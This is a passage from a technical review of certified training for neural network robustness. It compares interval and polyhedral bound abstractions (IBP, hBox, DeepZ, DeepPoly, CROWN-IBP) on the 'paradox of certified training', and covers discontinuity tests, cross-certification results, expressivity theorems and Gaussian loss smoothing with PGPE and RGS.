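4. Count a jump wherever a difference exceeds ten times the previous difference plus 10⁻⁵, and also exceeds ten times the following difference plus 10⁻⁵.

The test finds a jump in DeepPoly's bound for the earlier example, ReLU(x + w) + 1 with x in [−1, 1]. If w takes 500 evenly spaced values from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are about 0.004 apart. The bound is 1 up to w = 0 and equals w afterwards, so it drops by about 0.998 between the two values on either side of 0. The differences just before and after this drop are 0 and 0.004, which set thresholds of 0.00001 and 0.04, and the drop exceeds both. The small constant in the thresholds keeps rounding errors on flat stretches from counting as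 jumps. The test finds no jump in DeepZ's bound, which is (1 + w²)/2.

The test can miss jumps where the bound is already sloping. If the bound rises by 0.01 per step, for example, an upward jump has to exceed about 0.09 to count. When two jumps fall in neighbouring steps, the test misses both unless one is about ten times as large as the other, and several jumps within one step count at most once. The counts are therefore most likely to be too low for the abstractions that jump most often.

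The test can also give false alarms, because a continuous bound that climbs steeply within a single step and is flat on both sides looks like a jump. Repeating the test with finer spacing distinguishes the two, since a real jump keeps its size while a continuous climb eventually spreads over several steps. Finer spacing does not reveal jumps that lie off the line, and training is not confined to that line because it changes all the layers, for many images at once.

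The same 499 differences roughly measure sensitivity. For IBP and hBox, whose bounds are piecewise linear along the line, the differences stay constant between kinks and jumps. In the DeepZ example, they shrink from 0.004 to 0 and grow back to 0.004 without any kink.

### Jumps before, during and after training

Jovanović and colleagues looked for jumps on an ordinarily trained five-layer dense MNIST network at radius 0.15. As the theory predicts, they found jumps for hBox, DeepPoly and CROWN-IBP (R) and none for IBP and DeepZ. DeepPoly had the most jumps.

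They then tracked the bounds during certified training. The hBox bound jumped often at the start, when many ReLUs were switching between stable and unstable, and less often as the ReLUs settled. Later in training, DeepPoly had more jumps because a larger share of its ReLUs stayed unstable, and each unstable ReLU can change its lower slope. DeepZ was highly sensitive from very early on.

In an earlier version of the paper, the finished networks trained with hBox or DeepPoly had far fewer jumps than a network with ordinary training, yet they performed badly. Jovanović and colleagues suggest that the jumps had already harmed training by the time training removed them. That may be right, but plots of finished networks cannot confirm it.

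### The tightness score

The other property in the comparison is tightness. The scores in the first section are areas under the curve of the percentage of test images certified at each radius. The radii ran from 0 to 0.07, so certifying every image at every radius would give a score of 7.

Dividing the area by 100 gives the average radius that the abstraction certifies, counting 0 for images without any certificate and at most 0.07 for the rest. (For an abstraction that isn't monotone, it gives the average total length of the certified stretches of radii.)

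| Abstraction | Tightness score | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 0.0073 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 0.0176 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 0.0215 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 0.0300 |
| DeepPoly | 3.36 | 0.0336 |

Scores are comparable only on the same network and range of radii. DeepPoly scores 22.75 on an MNIST network trained against PGD at 0.3, partly because that network is more robust and partly because the radii there go up to 0.4. Balauca and colleagues later adopted the same metric.

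### Training with each of the five abstractions

The main experiment compares how many certificates each abstraction gives when it is also used for training. Jovanović and colleagues first circulated the work in 2021 under the title *Certified Defenses* and published the final version in 2022. They used four image datasets, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10. They trained a five-layer dense network and a three-layer convolutional one, with a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10.

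In each training run, the researchers computed the cross-entropy from the bounds of one abstraction, then used the same abstraction to certify the test images. In some runs they mixed this loss with the ordinary cross-entropy. They tuned the learning rate, regularisation and other settings for each abstraction on MNIST and reused them on FashionMNIST. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, at radius 0.3 for the first two datasets and 8/255 for the others.

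| Abstraction | MNIST, dense | MNIST, conv. | FashionMNIST, dense | FashionMNIST, conv. | SVHN, conv. | CIFAR-10, conv. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 74.0 | 86.8 | 40.4 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 57.0 | 83.7 | 39.6 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 70.5 | 75.4 | 41.1 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 64.2 | 69.8 | 35.0 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| DeepPoly | 57.3 | 70.2 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | out of memory |

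On the convolutional MNIST network, the order is almost the reverse of the tightness ranking. IBP, the loosest of the five, comes first in every column except one. Jovanović and colleagues call this the paradox of certified training and attribute it to IBP being the only one that is both continuous and insensitive. hBox is discontinuous, DeepZ is sensitive, and DeepPoly and CROWN-IBP (R) are both discontinuous and sensitive.

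### How far the explanation reaches

These labels predict that IBP should perform best, but not how the other four methods should rank. Ranking those four by their number of unfavourable properties would get part of the order wrong. CROWN-IBP (R) has both properties, but it beats DeepZ, which has one, in all six columns, and hBox in four.

As Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge, each property is better measured on a scale than labelled yes or no. CROWN-IBP (R) has fewer jumps than DeepPoly and a lower degree than DeepZ, which would explain why it beats both. The gap in degree is much wider under the lower count in the previous section. But hBox has a sensitivity of 1 and still reaches only 57.0% on the dense MNIST network, against 70.5% for CROWN-IBP (R), so jumps or tightness would have to account for the difference. With three adjustable properties and only five abstractions, it is easy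 to fit almost any ranking after the fact.

The finding that IBP trains best applies to large radii. On the dense MNIST network at radius 0.1, DeepZ reaches 92.5%, DeepPoly 91.6% and CROWN-IBP (R) 90.6%, all ahead of IBP at 89.5%. At 0.2, DeepZ still leads IBP by 85.1% to 82.4%, and IBP overtakes it only at 0.3. Jovanović and colleagues say that they concentrate on large radii because the paradox rarely appears at small ones. This fits their account, since fewer ReLUs are unstable at a small radius and only unstable ReLUs cause jumps or raise the degree.

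Some of the gaps could also be due to chance. Jovanović and colleagues repeated the MNIST and FashionMNIST runs with ten random seeds for IBP, but the other abstractions required too much computation to repeat. On the dense MNIST network, IBP ranged from 65.0% to 74.0% with a mean of 70.7%, so the published 74.0% is the best of the ten runs, and the single CROWN-IBP (R) run, at 70.5%, is about level with the IBP mean. Dense FashionMNIST is the only column where IBP does not have the best published result, but its ten-run mean there is 41.5%, slightly above the 41.1% of CROWN-IBP (R). The evidence is firmer on the convolutional MNIST network, where the worst of the ten IBP runs reached 85.0% and the best result from another abstraction was 83.7%.

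The paper also changes the training set-up on MNIST in eleven ways, including different initial weights, learning rates and optimisers, and smaller training sets. IBP stays ahead of the other four in 19 of the 22 comparisons. The largest exception is the dense network with a doubled learning rate, where CROWN-IBP (R) gets 70.3% and IBP 61.1%. hBox on the convolutional network falls from 83.7% to about 69% with two of the other initialisations, as one would expect from a discontinuous loss. But DeepPoly's bound is also discontinuous, and its results on the same network hardly depend on the initialisation.

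### Certifying with a different abstraction

Using one abstraction for both training and certification makes it hard to separate how robust the network is from how well that abstraction can prove it. Jovanović and colleagues therefore certified each trained network with all five abstractions. The next table shows the results for the convolutional MNIST network at radius 0.3. The last column gives the accuracy under a PGD attack, which is an upper limit on what any sound verifier could certify.

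| Trained with | IBP | hBox | CROWN-IBP (R) | DeepZ | DeepPoly | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 86.8 | 86.8 | 64.9 | 12.4 | 46.7 | 89.7 |
| hBox | 83.7 | 83.7 | 73.4 | 26.3 | 50.3 | 87.9 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 75.4 | 59.5 | 67.6 | 84.5 |
| DeepZ | 0.4 | 25.8 | 60.9 | 69.8 | 74.0 | 87.0 |
| DeepPoly | 0.0 | 0.3 | 55.1 | 65.2 | 70.2 | 84.3 |

(The published table has the DeepZ and DeepPoly headings the wrong way round. As printed, it contradicts the paper's main results for the networks trained with these two abstractions, so the columns here follow the main results.)

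On the network trained with IBP, IBP certifies 86.8% of the images, DeepPoly 46.7% and DeepZ 12.4%. The tightness ranking, which was measured on a network with ordinary training, does not predict these results. Even CROWN-IBP (R) does better than full DeepPoly, presumably because IBP bounds the hidden layers of such a network more tightly. Conversely, IBP certifies almost nothing on a network trained with DeepZ or DeepPoly.

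Anyone choosing a verifier therefore needs to know how the network was trained. For an IBP-trained network, it makes sense to run IBP first, which also needs the least compute, and to use other methods only on the images it fails to certify. One sound certificate per image is enough, even if other abstractions fail to certify that image. If the training method is unknown, a low score from one abstraction is weak evidence that the network is fragile.

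Complete verifiers avoid the problem because, with enough time, they either prove robustness or find a counterexample. According to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), researchers now generally use complete verification to measure certified accuracy. On the IBP-trained network above, complete verification could add at most 2.9 percentage points to the certified 86.8%, which would bring it up to the accuracy under attack. On the DeepZ-trained network, it could add up to 13.0 points to DeepPoly's 74.0%. IBP also leads DeepZ in accuracy under attack, but by 2.7 points, compared with 17.0 in the main comparison. Much of the paradox may therefore come from differences in how easily the networks can be certified, and less of it from differences in how robust they are.

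The cross-certification results also contain the best evidence that gradient descent on the hBox bound misses weights that hBox can certify better. hBox certifies 86.8% on the network trained with IBP, but training with hBox itself reached only 83.7%. On the dense network the gap is much larger, 74.0% against 57.0%.

DeepPoly also certifies more images on the DeepZ-trained network than on the DeepPoly-trained one, for both architectures and both radii (0.1 and 0.3) that the paper reports. The two relaxations have the same published sensitivity, but only DeepZ is continuous, so DeepPoly's jumps are the likely cause of the difference.

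These results give no evidence that training with DeepZ missed better weights, because in all four settings DeepZ certifies the most images on the network trained with it. The case that sensitivity, as distinct from discontinuity, harms training is therefore weaker. All of this rests on single runs and on counts of certified test images, whereas training minimises a loss on the training images.

### Attempts to repair the abstractions

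If discontinuity and sensitivity make training worse, removing them should help. Jovanović and colleagues generated all combinations of suitable upper and lower lines for the three kinds of ReLU (always active, always zero and unstable). They discarded unsound combinations and any for which another was provably tighter and no worse in continuity or sensitivity. They then added versions that switch between lines, blend the lines gradually, or take the hidden-layer bounds from IBP. None of these methods beat IBP in training.

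The three properties are hard to change separately. For example, one of the modified rules avoids the quotient in DeepPoly's upper line by using 0 ≤ r ≤ v − l for an unstable ReLU. This makes all coefficients of v either 0 or 1, but for l = −1 and u = 3, the area between the lines grows from 2 to 8. The rule still jumps when the ReLU becomes stable, and removing those jumps loses most of the remaining tightness.

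hBox fares no better. Replacing its interval with the diagonal strip v ≤ r ≤ v − l gives a much looser abstraction, and extending the strip to ReLUs that always output 0 makes it continuous, but with a tightness score of 0.00.

In the 2021 version, Jovanović and colleagues also trained a small network with the triangle relaxation, which has no jumps, by solving linear programs during training, and called the first results promising. Jovanović (2022), in *Why Tighter Convex Relaxations Harm Certified Training*, still thought an abstraction with all the favourable properties might exist, but saw more promise in changing the training procedure. The mixed method CROWN-IBP, for example, gradually moves from the CROWN-IBP (R) loss to the IBP loss during training and certifies with IBP. It beats plain IBP in four of the six columns of the main comparison, and on the dense FashionMNIST network it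 reaches 47.9%, against 40.4% for IBP.

### Intervals with adjustable jumps

A separate experiment comes closer to isolating continuity. It starts from IBP and deliberately loosens the interval [l, u] before each ReLU. The continuous version uses [l − ω, u + ω], where ω controls the looseness. The discontinuous version adds an amount that varies between 0 and ω:

[l − ω(⌈Fl⌉ − Fl), u + ω(Fu − ⌊Fu⌋)].

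The brackets ⌈ ⌉ and ⌊ ⌋ round up and down to whole numbers. With ω = 1 and F = 1, an upper end of 2.3 becomes 2.6, one of 2.99 becomes 3.98, and one of exactly 3 stays at 3. The bound therefore rises between whole numbers and drops back at each one, and a larger F puts the drops closer together. For the same ω, the discontinuous version is always tighter than the continuous one.

Jovanović and colleagues trained the convolutional MNIST network with four random seeds per setting. The average certified accuracies at radius 0.3 include the following.

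| Version | ω = 0.01 | ω = 1 | ω = 2 | ω = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 85.4 | 80.0 | 73.4 | 45.4 |
| Jumps, F = 1 | 85.8 | 81.8 | 78.3 | 73.8 |
| Jumps, F = 100 | 86.1 | 79.9 | 68.0 | 20.1 |
| Jumps, F = 1,000 | 86.1 | 57.0 | 11.3 | 11.3 |

(An accuracy of 11.3% is what a network gets by giving every image the same label.)

With few jumps, the tighter version does better at every looseness shown, by 28 points at ω = 3. A discontinuous abstraction can therefore be better for training if it is sufficiently tighter. As F grows, the advantage disappears and training eventually collapses, although the average looseness stays about the same. At ω = 0.01 the jumps are tiny, and the differences are not much larger than the variation between seeds.

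This is the paper's most direct evidence that jumps do harm, but F also changes the gradients. Between two jumps, the loosened end of the interval moves 1 + ωF times as fast as the original. With ω = 1 and F = 1,000, the gradient at each ReLU is 1,001 times as steep as the overall trend. Any bound that keeps jumping back must have misleading gradients like these between jumps, so the experiment cannot show how much of the damage comes from the jumps and how much from the gradients.

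### Other explanations

In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) ask why IBP works so well despite being loose. They answer that IBP training produces networks on which IBP is no longer loose. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions on the weight matrices for IBP bounds to be exact, first for networks without ReLUs.

For two affine layers, IBP is exact only if |W₂| |W₁| equals |W₂W₁|, which means that all paths from a given input to a given output contribute with the same sign, so none cancel. The matrix [[1, 1], [1, −1]] from the ten-layer example violates this condition when applied twice. A network that has to avoid cancellation can represent fewer functions, and Mao and colleagues use this strong regularisation to explain why robust training reduces accuracy.

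In their experiments, every IBP-based training method made the IBP bounds much tighter, while methods that did not use IBP had no such effect. The amount of tightening depended more on the size of the input region passed through the network during training than on the radius to be certified. This matches the cross-certification results, where IBP's certified accuracy is within 2.9 points of the accuracy under attack on the network trained with IBP, but IBP certifies almost nothing on networks trained with DeepZ or DeepPoly.

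The two accounts are compatible. Mao and colleagues' account explains why IBP's looseness does so little harm after training, which continuity and sensitivity do not explain. But it doesn't explain why training with hBox ends at worse weights than training with IBP, even when hBox is used for certification. Jumps in the loss remain the better explanation for that difference.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still reports the paradox. Its review of earlier methods states that training with tighter abstractions consistently gives worse results than IBP-based training, and cites discontinuity and harder optimisation as the reasons. Balauca and colleagues attempted a more direct test of the discontinuity explanation by smoothing the loss to remove its jumps without loosening the abstraction.

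## Training with tight abstractions by smoothing the loss

Smoothing the loss helps only if there are better weights for gradient descent to find when training with a tight abstraction. There are theoretical reasons to expect that such weights exist, but there are also limits on how much any of these abstractions can gain.

### What a tighter abstraction could gain

The theorem by Jovanović and colleagues about the best possible weights, introduced earlier, comes down to two inequalities. Let C(θ, r) be the share of a fixed set of images that abstraction r certifies with weights θ. If r₁ is strictly tighter than r₂, and θ₁ and θ₂ are their best weights, then

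C(θ₂, r₂) ≤ C(θ₂, r₁) ≤ C(θ₁, r₁).

The proof requires only that r₁ certify whatever r₂ certifies, so the theorem covers hBox and IBP. It does not cover DeepPoly and IBP, since each certifies some images that the other misses, but it does cover a verifier that runs both and keeps the higher lower bound. The gain may be zero, so we need to know which functions networks can compute in a form that each abstraction bounds well.

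*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) proves that even IBP can give nearly exact bounds if the network is chosen suitably. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance η > 0, there is a finite ReLU network whose IBP bounds on every box in the region are within η of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box. The construction cuts the range of f into thin slices and uses one subnetwork per slice, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as f increases through the slice. On a given box, only the slices near the minimum and maximum of f contribute any error.

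So a large enough network can give an IBP certificate for every image in a finite training set, provided that the balls around images of different classes don't touch. In that case we can choose, for each class, a continuous score that is 1 on the balls of that class and 0 on all the others, and approximate these scores to within 1/4. On each ball, IBP then bounds the right score from below by 3/4 and every other score from above by 1/4.

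Exact bounds are harder to get. In *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2022) prove that no network for a non-invertible function, meaning one with a turning point such as x = 0 for |x|, has exact IBP bounds everywhere. The result does not apply to functions that are merely flat in places, like ReLU. They also show that some simple datasets can be classified robustly, but that interval analysis cannot prove this robustness for any network. These are presumably datasets whose balls touch, since the construction above handles the rest.

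*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* extends the question to tighter abstractions. It calls an abstraction precise for a network if the output bounds equal the true minimum and maximum on every input box. For functions of one variable made of finitely many straight pieces, the results are as follows:

- IBP is precise for some network computing f whenever f is monotone (always rising or always falling, possibly with flat parts).
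- DeepPoly with a fixed lower slope, and the triangle relaxation, also manage this for every convex f.
- Multi-neuron abstractions, which bound several ReLUs of a layer jointly, manage it for every f of this kind.

The function |x| on [−1, 1] shows the difference. Its true range is 0 to 1, and two small networks compute it.

| Abstraction | ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 2 ReLU(x) − x |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0 to 2 | −1 to 3 |
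| DeepPoly, lower slope 0 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Triangle | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The triangle relaxation is precise for both networks, while DeepPoly is precise for only one. For a convex function with ten bends, each of the ten ReLUs can face either way under the triangle relaxation, which gives 1,024 suitable networks of this simple form, compared with only one under DeepPoly with lower slope 0. A tighter abstraction thus gives training more good solutions, even when a looser one is also precise for some network that represents the same function.

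With two inputs, the advantage of precision disappears for all abstractions that treat each ReLU separately. The network y + ReLU(x − y) computes max(x, y). On the unit square, x − y lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle's upper line gives

y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2 ≤ 3/2,

although the true maximum is 1. Rewriting the network does not help. In any finite ReLU network for max(x, y), there is some point on the line x = y near which every ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on that line. Near that point, replacing the whole network with a linear function plus one multiple of ReLU(x − y) makes the triangle bounds no looser, and we have just seen that this simple network has inexact bounds. No single-neuron abstraction is tighter than the triangle, so none is precise for max(x, y).

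### Bounding several ReLUs together

In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) study abstractions that capture how neurons depend on each other. For max(x, y) on the unit square, bounding ReLU(x − y) jointly with both inputs adds the constraints ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y and ReLU(x − y) ≤ x. The first gives max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1, which is the exact upper bound.

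Even the tightest layer-by-layer abstraction, which takes the convex hull of each layer's possible input-output pairs, fails on deeper networks. In one example, the first layer and its ReLUs map a square of inputs to a set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 on the reachable set. But the convex hull contains (1, 1), where the value is 0, so the lower bound is at most 0. Scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large. Abstractions that span several layers, but not the whole network, fail in the same way.

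On the positive side, the paper proves that for any function made of finitely many linear pieces and any convex input region, some network computes the function there and has exact multi-neuron bounds. It presents this as impossible for single-neuron abstractions, but the two results ask for different things. The impossibility result for max(x, y) requires exact bounds on every box, whereas here the region is fixed before we choose the network. For a fixed region, even IBP can be exact. If the output z ranges from a to b there, we append two ReLUs that compute

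a + ReLU(b − a − ReLU(b − z)).

This equals z on the whole region, and IBP bounds it between a and b. The bounds may be loose again on a smaller box. The max(x, y) example is better evidence for multi-neuron abstractions, because the joint constraints give exact bounds for that network on every box.

These theorems concern whether a suitable network of any size exists. For a network of fixed size, *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* only hypothesises that tighter abstractions leave more usable weights. Testing this requires an optimiser that works on the losses these tighter abstractions produce.

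### Averaging over nearby weights

Balauca and colleagues replace the certified training loss L(θ) with its average over random changes of the weights:

L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + e)],

where the coordinates of e are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. They call this Gaussian loss smoothing. The abstraction keeps its tightness, since each value of L still comes from the same bounds.

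The theorem requires that L does not grow too fast. For some δ between 0 and 2, |L(θ)| · exp(−|θ|^(2−δ)) must stay bounded. Then L_σ is continuous and infinitely differentiable, and it is Lipschitz continuous on any bounded region of weights. A loss that grew like exp(θ²) would violate the condition, and its average would be infinite for σ² ≥ 1/2. Certified cross-entropy satisfies the condition because, for all five abstractions, it grows no faster than a polynomial in the weights.

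Smoothness follows because, with t = θ + e, the average becomes an integral of L(t) against a normal density centred at θ. Moving θ changes only the density, which is smooth, and the jumps of L stay where they are inside the integral. For one weight, this gives the slope

L_σ′(θ) = E[L(θ + e) · e]/σ²,

which involves values of L and no derivative of it.

The theorem also states that smoothing makes local minima less sharp, where sharpness is how far the loss rises around a minimum before another one begins. The proof of this part covers only symmetric minima and assumes σ is small enough to ignore everything outside the minimum's surroundings.

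### The one-neuron jump, smoothed

For ReLU(x + w) + 1 with x in [−1, 1], DeepPoly's lower bound is 1 for w ≤ 0 and w for w > 0. Write φ for the standard normal density and Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Averaging over weight changes gives

B_σ(w) = Φ(−w/σ) + w Φ(w/σ) + σ φ(w/σ),

with slope Φ(w/σ) − φ(w/σ)/σ. The drop from 1 to 0 has become a steep but continuous descent, and the second term of the slope accounts for it. At w = 0 and σ = 0.25, the smoothed value is about 0.60.

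Suppose again that this curve is a loss to minimise. The original curve comes arbitrarily close to 0 just to the right of the jump.

| σ | Lowest point of the smoothed curve | Smoothed value there | DeepPoly bound at that w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | w = 0.027 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| 0.25 | w = 0.277 | 0.428 | 0.277 |
| 1 | w = −0.303 | 0.885 | 1 |

With σ = 0.01, the minimum is in nearly the right place, but the smoothed drop is so narrow that gradient descent from w = 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.2 still steps over it and gets stuck, as it did without smoothing. With σ = 0.25, the same descent moves to 0.35, 0.29 and then 0.28, where it settles. Once σ exceeds about 0.8, the minimum moves to the wrong side of the jump, and descent ends where the original loss is highest.

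When training raises the bound instead, it sometimes needs to cross a jump. In the earlier example with margin ReLU(x + w) + 1 + w/2, the better weights lie beyond DeepPoly's drop at w = 0. With smoothing at σ = 0.25, gradient ascent stops at about w = −0.36, before the drop. With σ above about 0.44, the smoothed slope is positive everywhere, and ascent continues to the better weights. The right σ depends on the width of the obstacle, which nobody knows in advance for a real network.

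Balauca and colleagues plotted the loss of a small convolutional network along the direction of DeepPoly's gradient. A σ of 10⁻⁶ left an undesirable local minimum in place, 5 · 10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5 · 10⁻⁴ made the curve almost flat. Yet even larger values, between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², worked best when they trained with the first algorithm below, so plots along a single line are evidently a poor guide to choosing σ.

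### Two ways to estimate the smoothed gradient

No one can compute the average over all weight changes exactly, so the paper uses two approximations.

**PGPE** (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration) needs only loss values. At each step it does the following:

1. Draw random weight changes e₁, e₂ and so on.
2. For each, compute the loss at θ + eᵢ and at θ − eᵢ.
3. Add up the changes eᵢ, each multiplied by the first loss minus the second, and use the suitably scaled sum as the gradient.

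PGPE also adjusts σ, lowering it if larger weight changes tend to give above-average losses and raising it if they tend to give below-average losses.

At w = 0.1 on the one-neuron curve, the ordinary slope is 1, so descent would move toward the jump. With σ = 0.25, changing the weight by 0.3 in each direction gives the values 0.4 and 1, and the slope estimate from this pair is 0.3 · (0.4 − 1)/(2 · 0.25²) = −1.44, so descent moves away from the jump. Estimates from single pairs vary widely, but they average to the exact smoothed slope, about −0.82.

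PGPE does not differentiate the loss, so it also works with bounds that cannot be differentiated during training. Its weakness is that it needs many loss values. The main experiments used 256 per step, in 128 pairs, so each gradient estimate lies in a space of at most 128 dimensions, while the small MNIST network has about 5,200 parameters.

**RGS** (randomised gradient smoothing) computes the ordinary gradient at a few randomly shifted copies of the weights and averages the results. Balauca and colleagues used only two shifts per step. Each gradient covers all parameters, so RGS scales to larger networks. For the five-layer network on MNIST, they estimated that an epoch (one pass through the training data) takes about 40 GPU-hours with PGPE and 1 with RGS. The PGPE figure comes from running a single epoch.

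The shortcut fails exactly where the loss jumps, because the gradient on either side does not reflect the jump. On the one-neuron curve, RGS averages slopes of 0 and 1 and gets Φ(w/σ). It misses the term −φ(w/σ)/σ in the gradient of the smoothed loss, so descent crosses the jump whatever σ is. In general, if a loss is the sum of a continuous part and a step function that is flat between its jumps, RGS minimises only the continuous part. Ignoring the jumps can help or harm, and for the margin with w/2 it is the right choice.

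With several weights, there may be no such continuous part. The paper's example is w₁ · sign(w₂), which equals w₁ when w₂ is positive and −w₁ when w₂ is negative. Its gradient has no w₂ component, but the w₁ component depends on w₂. The averaged gradients are not the gradient of any function, so the outcome of RGS depends on the path it takes. The smoothing theorem therefore applies to PGPE, in the limit of many samples, but not to RGS on a discontinuous loss.

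### Results on small networks

The first experiments compare ordinary gradient training with PGPE on CNN3, a network with two convolutional layers and an output layer. The same complete verifier, MN-BaB, evaluated every network, so differences in certified accuracy no longer depend on whether the verifier matches the training method. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, with ordinary training first and PGPE second.

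| Abstraction | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23 / 87.02 | 77.23 / 74.00 | 37.69 / 34.09 | 25.72 / 21.75 |
| hBox | 88.18 / 90.57 | 57.86 / 70.52 | – | – |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 88.76 / 90.23 | 70.55 / 71.95 | 35.75 / 37.51 | 22.66 / 21.40 |
| DeepPoly | 90.04 / 91.53 | 66.69 / 74.28 | 36.72 / 38.95 | 22.97 / 22.19 |

With ordinary training, IBP has the best result in every column, so the paradox persists under complete verification. At radius 0.3 on MNIST, IBP's verified accuracy is more than ten points higher than DeepPoly's, and its accuracy under attack is higher by about the same amount. On this network, ordinary DeepPoly training produces weights that are actually less robust.

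With PGPE, DeepPoly comes first in every column, but it leads IBP by less than half a point at the two large radii. hBox gains the most, with an increase of 12.7 points on MNIST at radius 0.3, which fits the earlier evidence that jumps harm its training. When each abstraction's best result is compared, DeepPoly beats IBP by only 0.3 and 1.3 points at the two small radii and loses by 3.0 and 2.8 points at the two large ones.

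Ordinary training starts from random weights, scaled by a method designed for IBP, but PGPE is so slow that Balauca and colleagues start it from a network already trained against PGD attacks. Part of PGPE's gain could therefore come from the adversarial training. In a separate MNIST test with DeepPoly, the starting network already had 94.02% certified accuracy, and PGPE with 256 loss values per step raised it to 94.19%. Using 1,024 values gave 94.50% and took 1,192 GPU-hours.

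Comparing the abstractions under PGPE avoids this difference, but the shared starting point probably favours DeepPoly. On an MNIST network trained against PGD at 0.3, Jovanović and colleagues measured a tightness of only 1.94 for IBP, compared with 22.75 for DeepPoly. IBP training that starts from such a network therefore has to tighten its bounds much more.

PGPE also made training possible with α-CROWN, a version of DeepPoly that adjusts the lower slopes to tighten the final bound. With a 1,100-parameter network on MNIST at 0.1, α-CROWN reached 85.15%, compared with 85.00% for DeepPoly under PGPE and 82.46% for ordinary IBP training. Its 0.15-point gain over DeepPoly corresponds to 15 test images, and training took more than three times as much GPU time per epoch.

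### Results on larger networks

RGS gives a fairer test of smoothing because it uses the same schedule and initial weights as ordinary training. The next table compares certified accuracies at small radii, which again come from MN-BaB for the two smaller networks. MTL-IBP is one of the leading methods that combine IBP bounds with adversarial training. CNN5-L is a wider version of the five-layer CNN5, with about 1.25 million parameters. CNN7 has 13 to 17 million.

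| Network and training | MNIST, 0.1 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN5, IBP | 95.82 | 45.36 | 13.92 |
| CNN5, MTL-IBP | 96.25 | 53.81 | 18.07 |
| CNN5, DeepPoly | 95.95 | 53.16 | – |
| CNN5, DeepPoly with RGS | 97.15 | 54.91 | 19.73 |
| CNN5-L, MTL-IBP | 97.17 | 56.36 | – |
| CNN5-L, DeepPoly with RGS | 97.61 | 59.34 | – |
| CNN7, IBP | 98.26 | 55.99 | 19.82 |
| CNN7, MTL-IBP | – | 63.24 | 27.73 |

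On CNN5, RGS adds 1.2 points to DeepPoly on MNIST and 1.75 on CIFAR-10. DeepPoly without smoothing already beats IBP by 7.8 points on CIFAR-10, so less than a fifth of the smoothed version's lead over IBP comes from smoothing, and the rest from the abstraction. The statement in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that tighter abstractions consistently do worse than IBP is therefore too broad for small radii.

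The most impressive result is on CNN5-L, where DeepPoly with RGS beats MTL-IBP by three points on CIFAR-10 and also classifies more unperturbed images correctly (72.64% against 70.60%). Since there is no run of DeepPoly without RGS on this network, we can't tell how much of the lead is due to smoothing. Balauca and colleagues tuned MTL-IBP extensively but report one selected setting per method. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* argues that such comparisons can mislead, and recommends comparing methods across the whole trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy.

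The success of RGS also complicates the explanation, because RGS cannot detect jumps and so can't improve training by steering around them. It may help by averaging out gradients that vary sharply as the weights change, which would suggest that sensitivity is the problem. Adding noise to the weights could also help any network, but in a comparison on CNN3, only the abstractions with difficult losses benefited. On MNIST at 0.1, RGS raised DeepPoly from 90.04% to 91.88% and CROWN-IBP (R) from 88.76% to 90.71%, while IBP fell from 91.23% to 90.46%.

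### Large radii and cost

Smoothing has not made DeepPoly competitive at large radii when training starts from scratch. With CNN5 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DeepPoly with RGS reaches 25.25%, compared with 29.12% for IBP and 29.62% for MTL-IBP. Balauca and colleagues speculate that a large radius makes many more ReLUs unstable, so the network needs IBP's strong regularisation to be certifiable at all.

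When it starts from the IBP-trained network instead, training with DeepPoly and RGS raises certified accuracy from 29.12% to 29.25% on CIFAR-10, and from 87.71% to 88.69% on MNIST at 0.3, level with MTL-IBP's 88.68%. Ordinary accuracy also rises. This is consistent with DeepPoly improving weights once IBP has reduced the number of unstable ReLUs, but no control run had the same amount of extra IBP training.

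The compute required is a serious obstacle. For CNN5 on CIFAR-10, IBP training takes one hour on a single GPU and MTL-IBP a little over three. DeepPoly with RGS needs about 350 GPU-hours, at 2.2 GPU-hours per epoch for 160 epochs. RGS only doubles the work, so most of that time comes from computing and differentiating DeepPoly's bounds. The compute requirement is why there are no DeepPoly results for CNN7, the network on which MTL-IBP reaches 63.24%. On this evidence, a larger network with bounds that are faster to compute is still the better option for someone who is free to choose the network. Tight abstractions are more attractive when the network has to be small, as in an embedded medical device.

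Later work has mostly stayed with IBP. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls it the method of choice for computing bounds in certified training because it is easy to optimise, and cites smoothing as an attempt to overcome the difficulties of tighter abstractions. Mao, Zhang and Vechev suggest training with multi-neuron abstractions, but leave practical algorithms to future work.

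## Combining bounds with adversarial training

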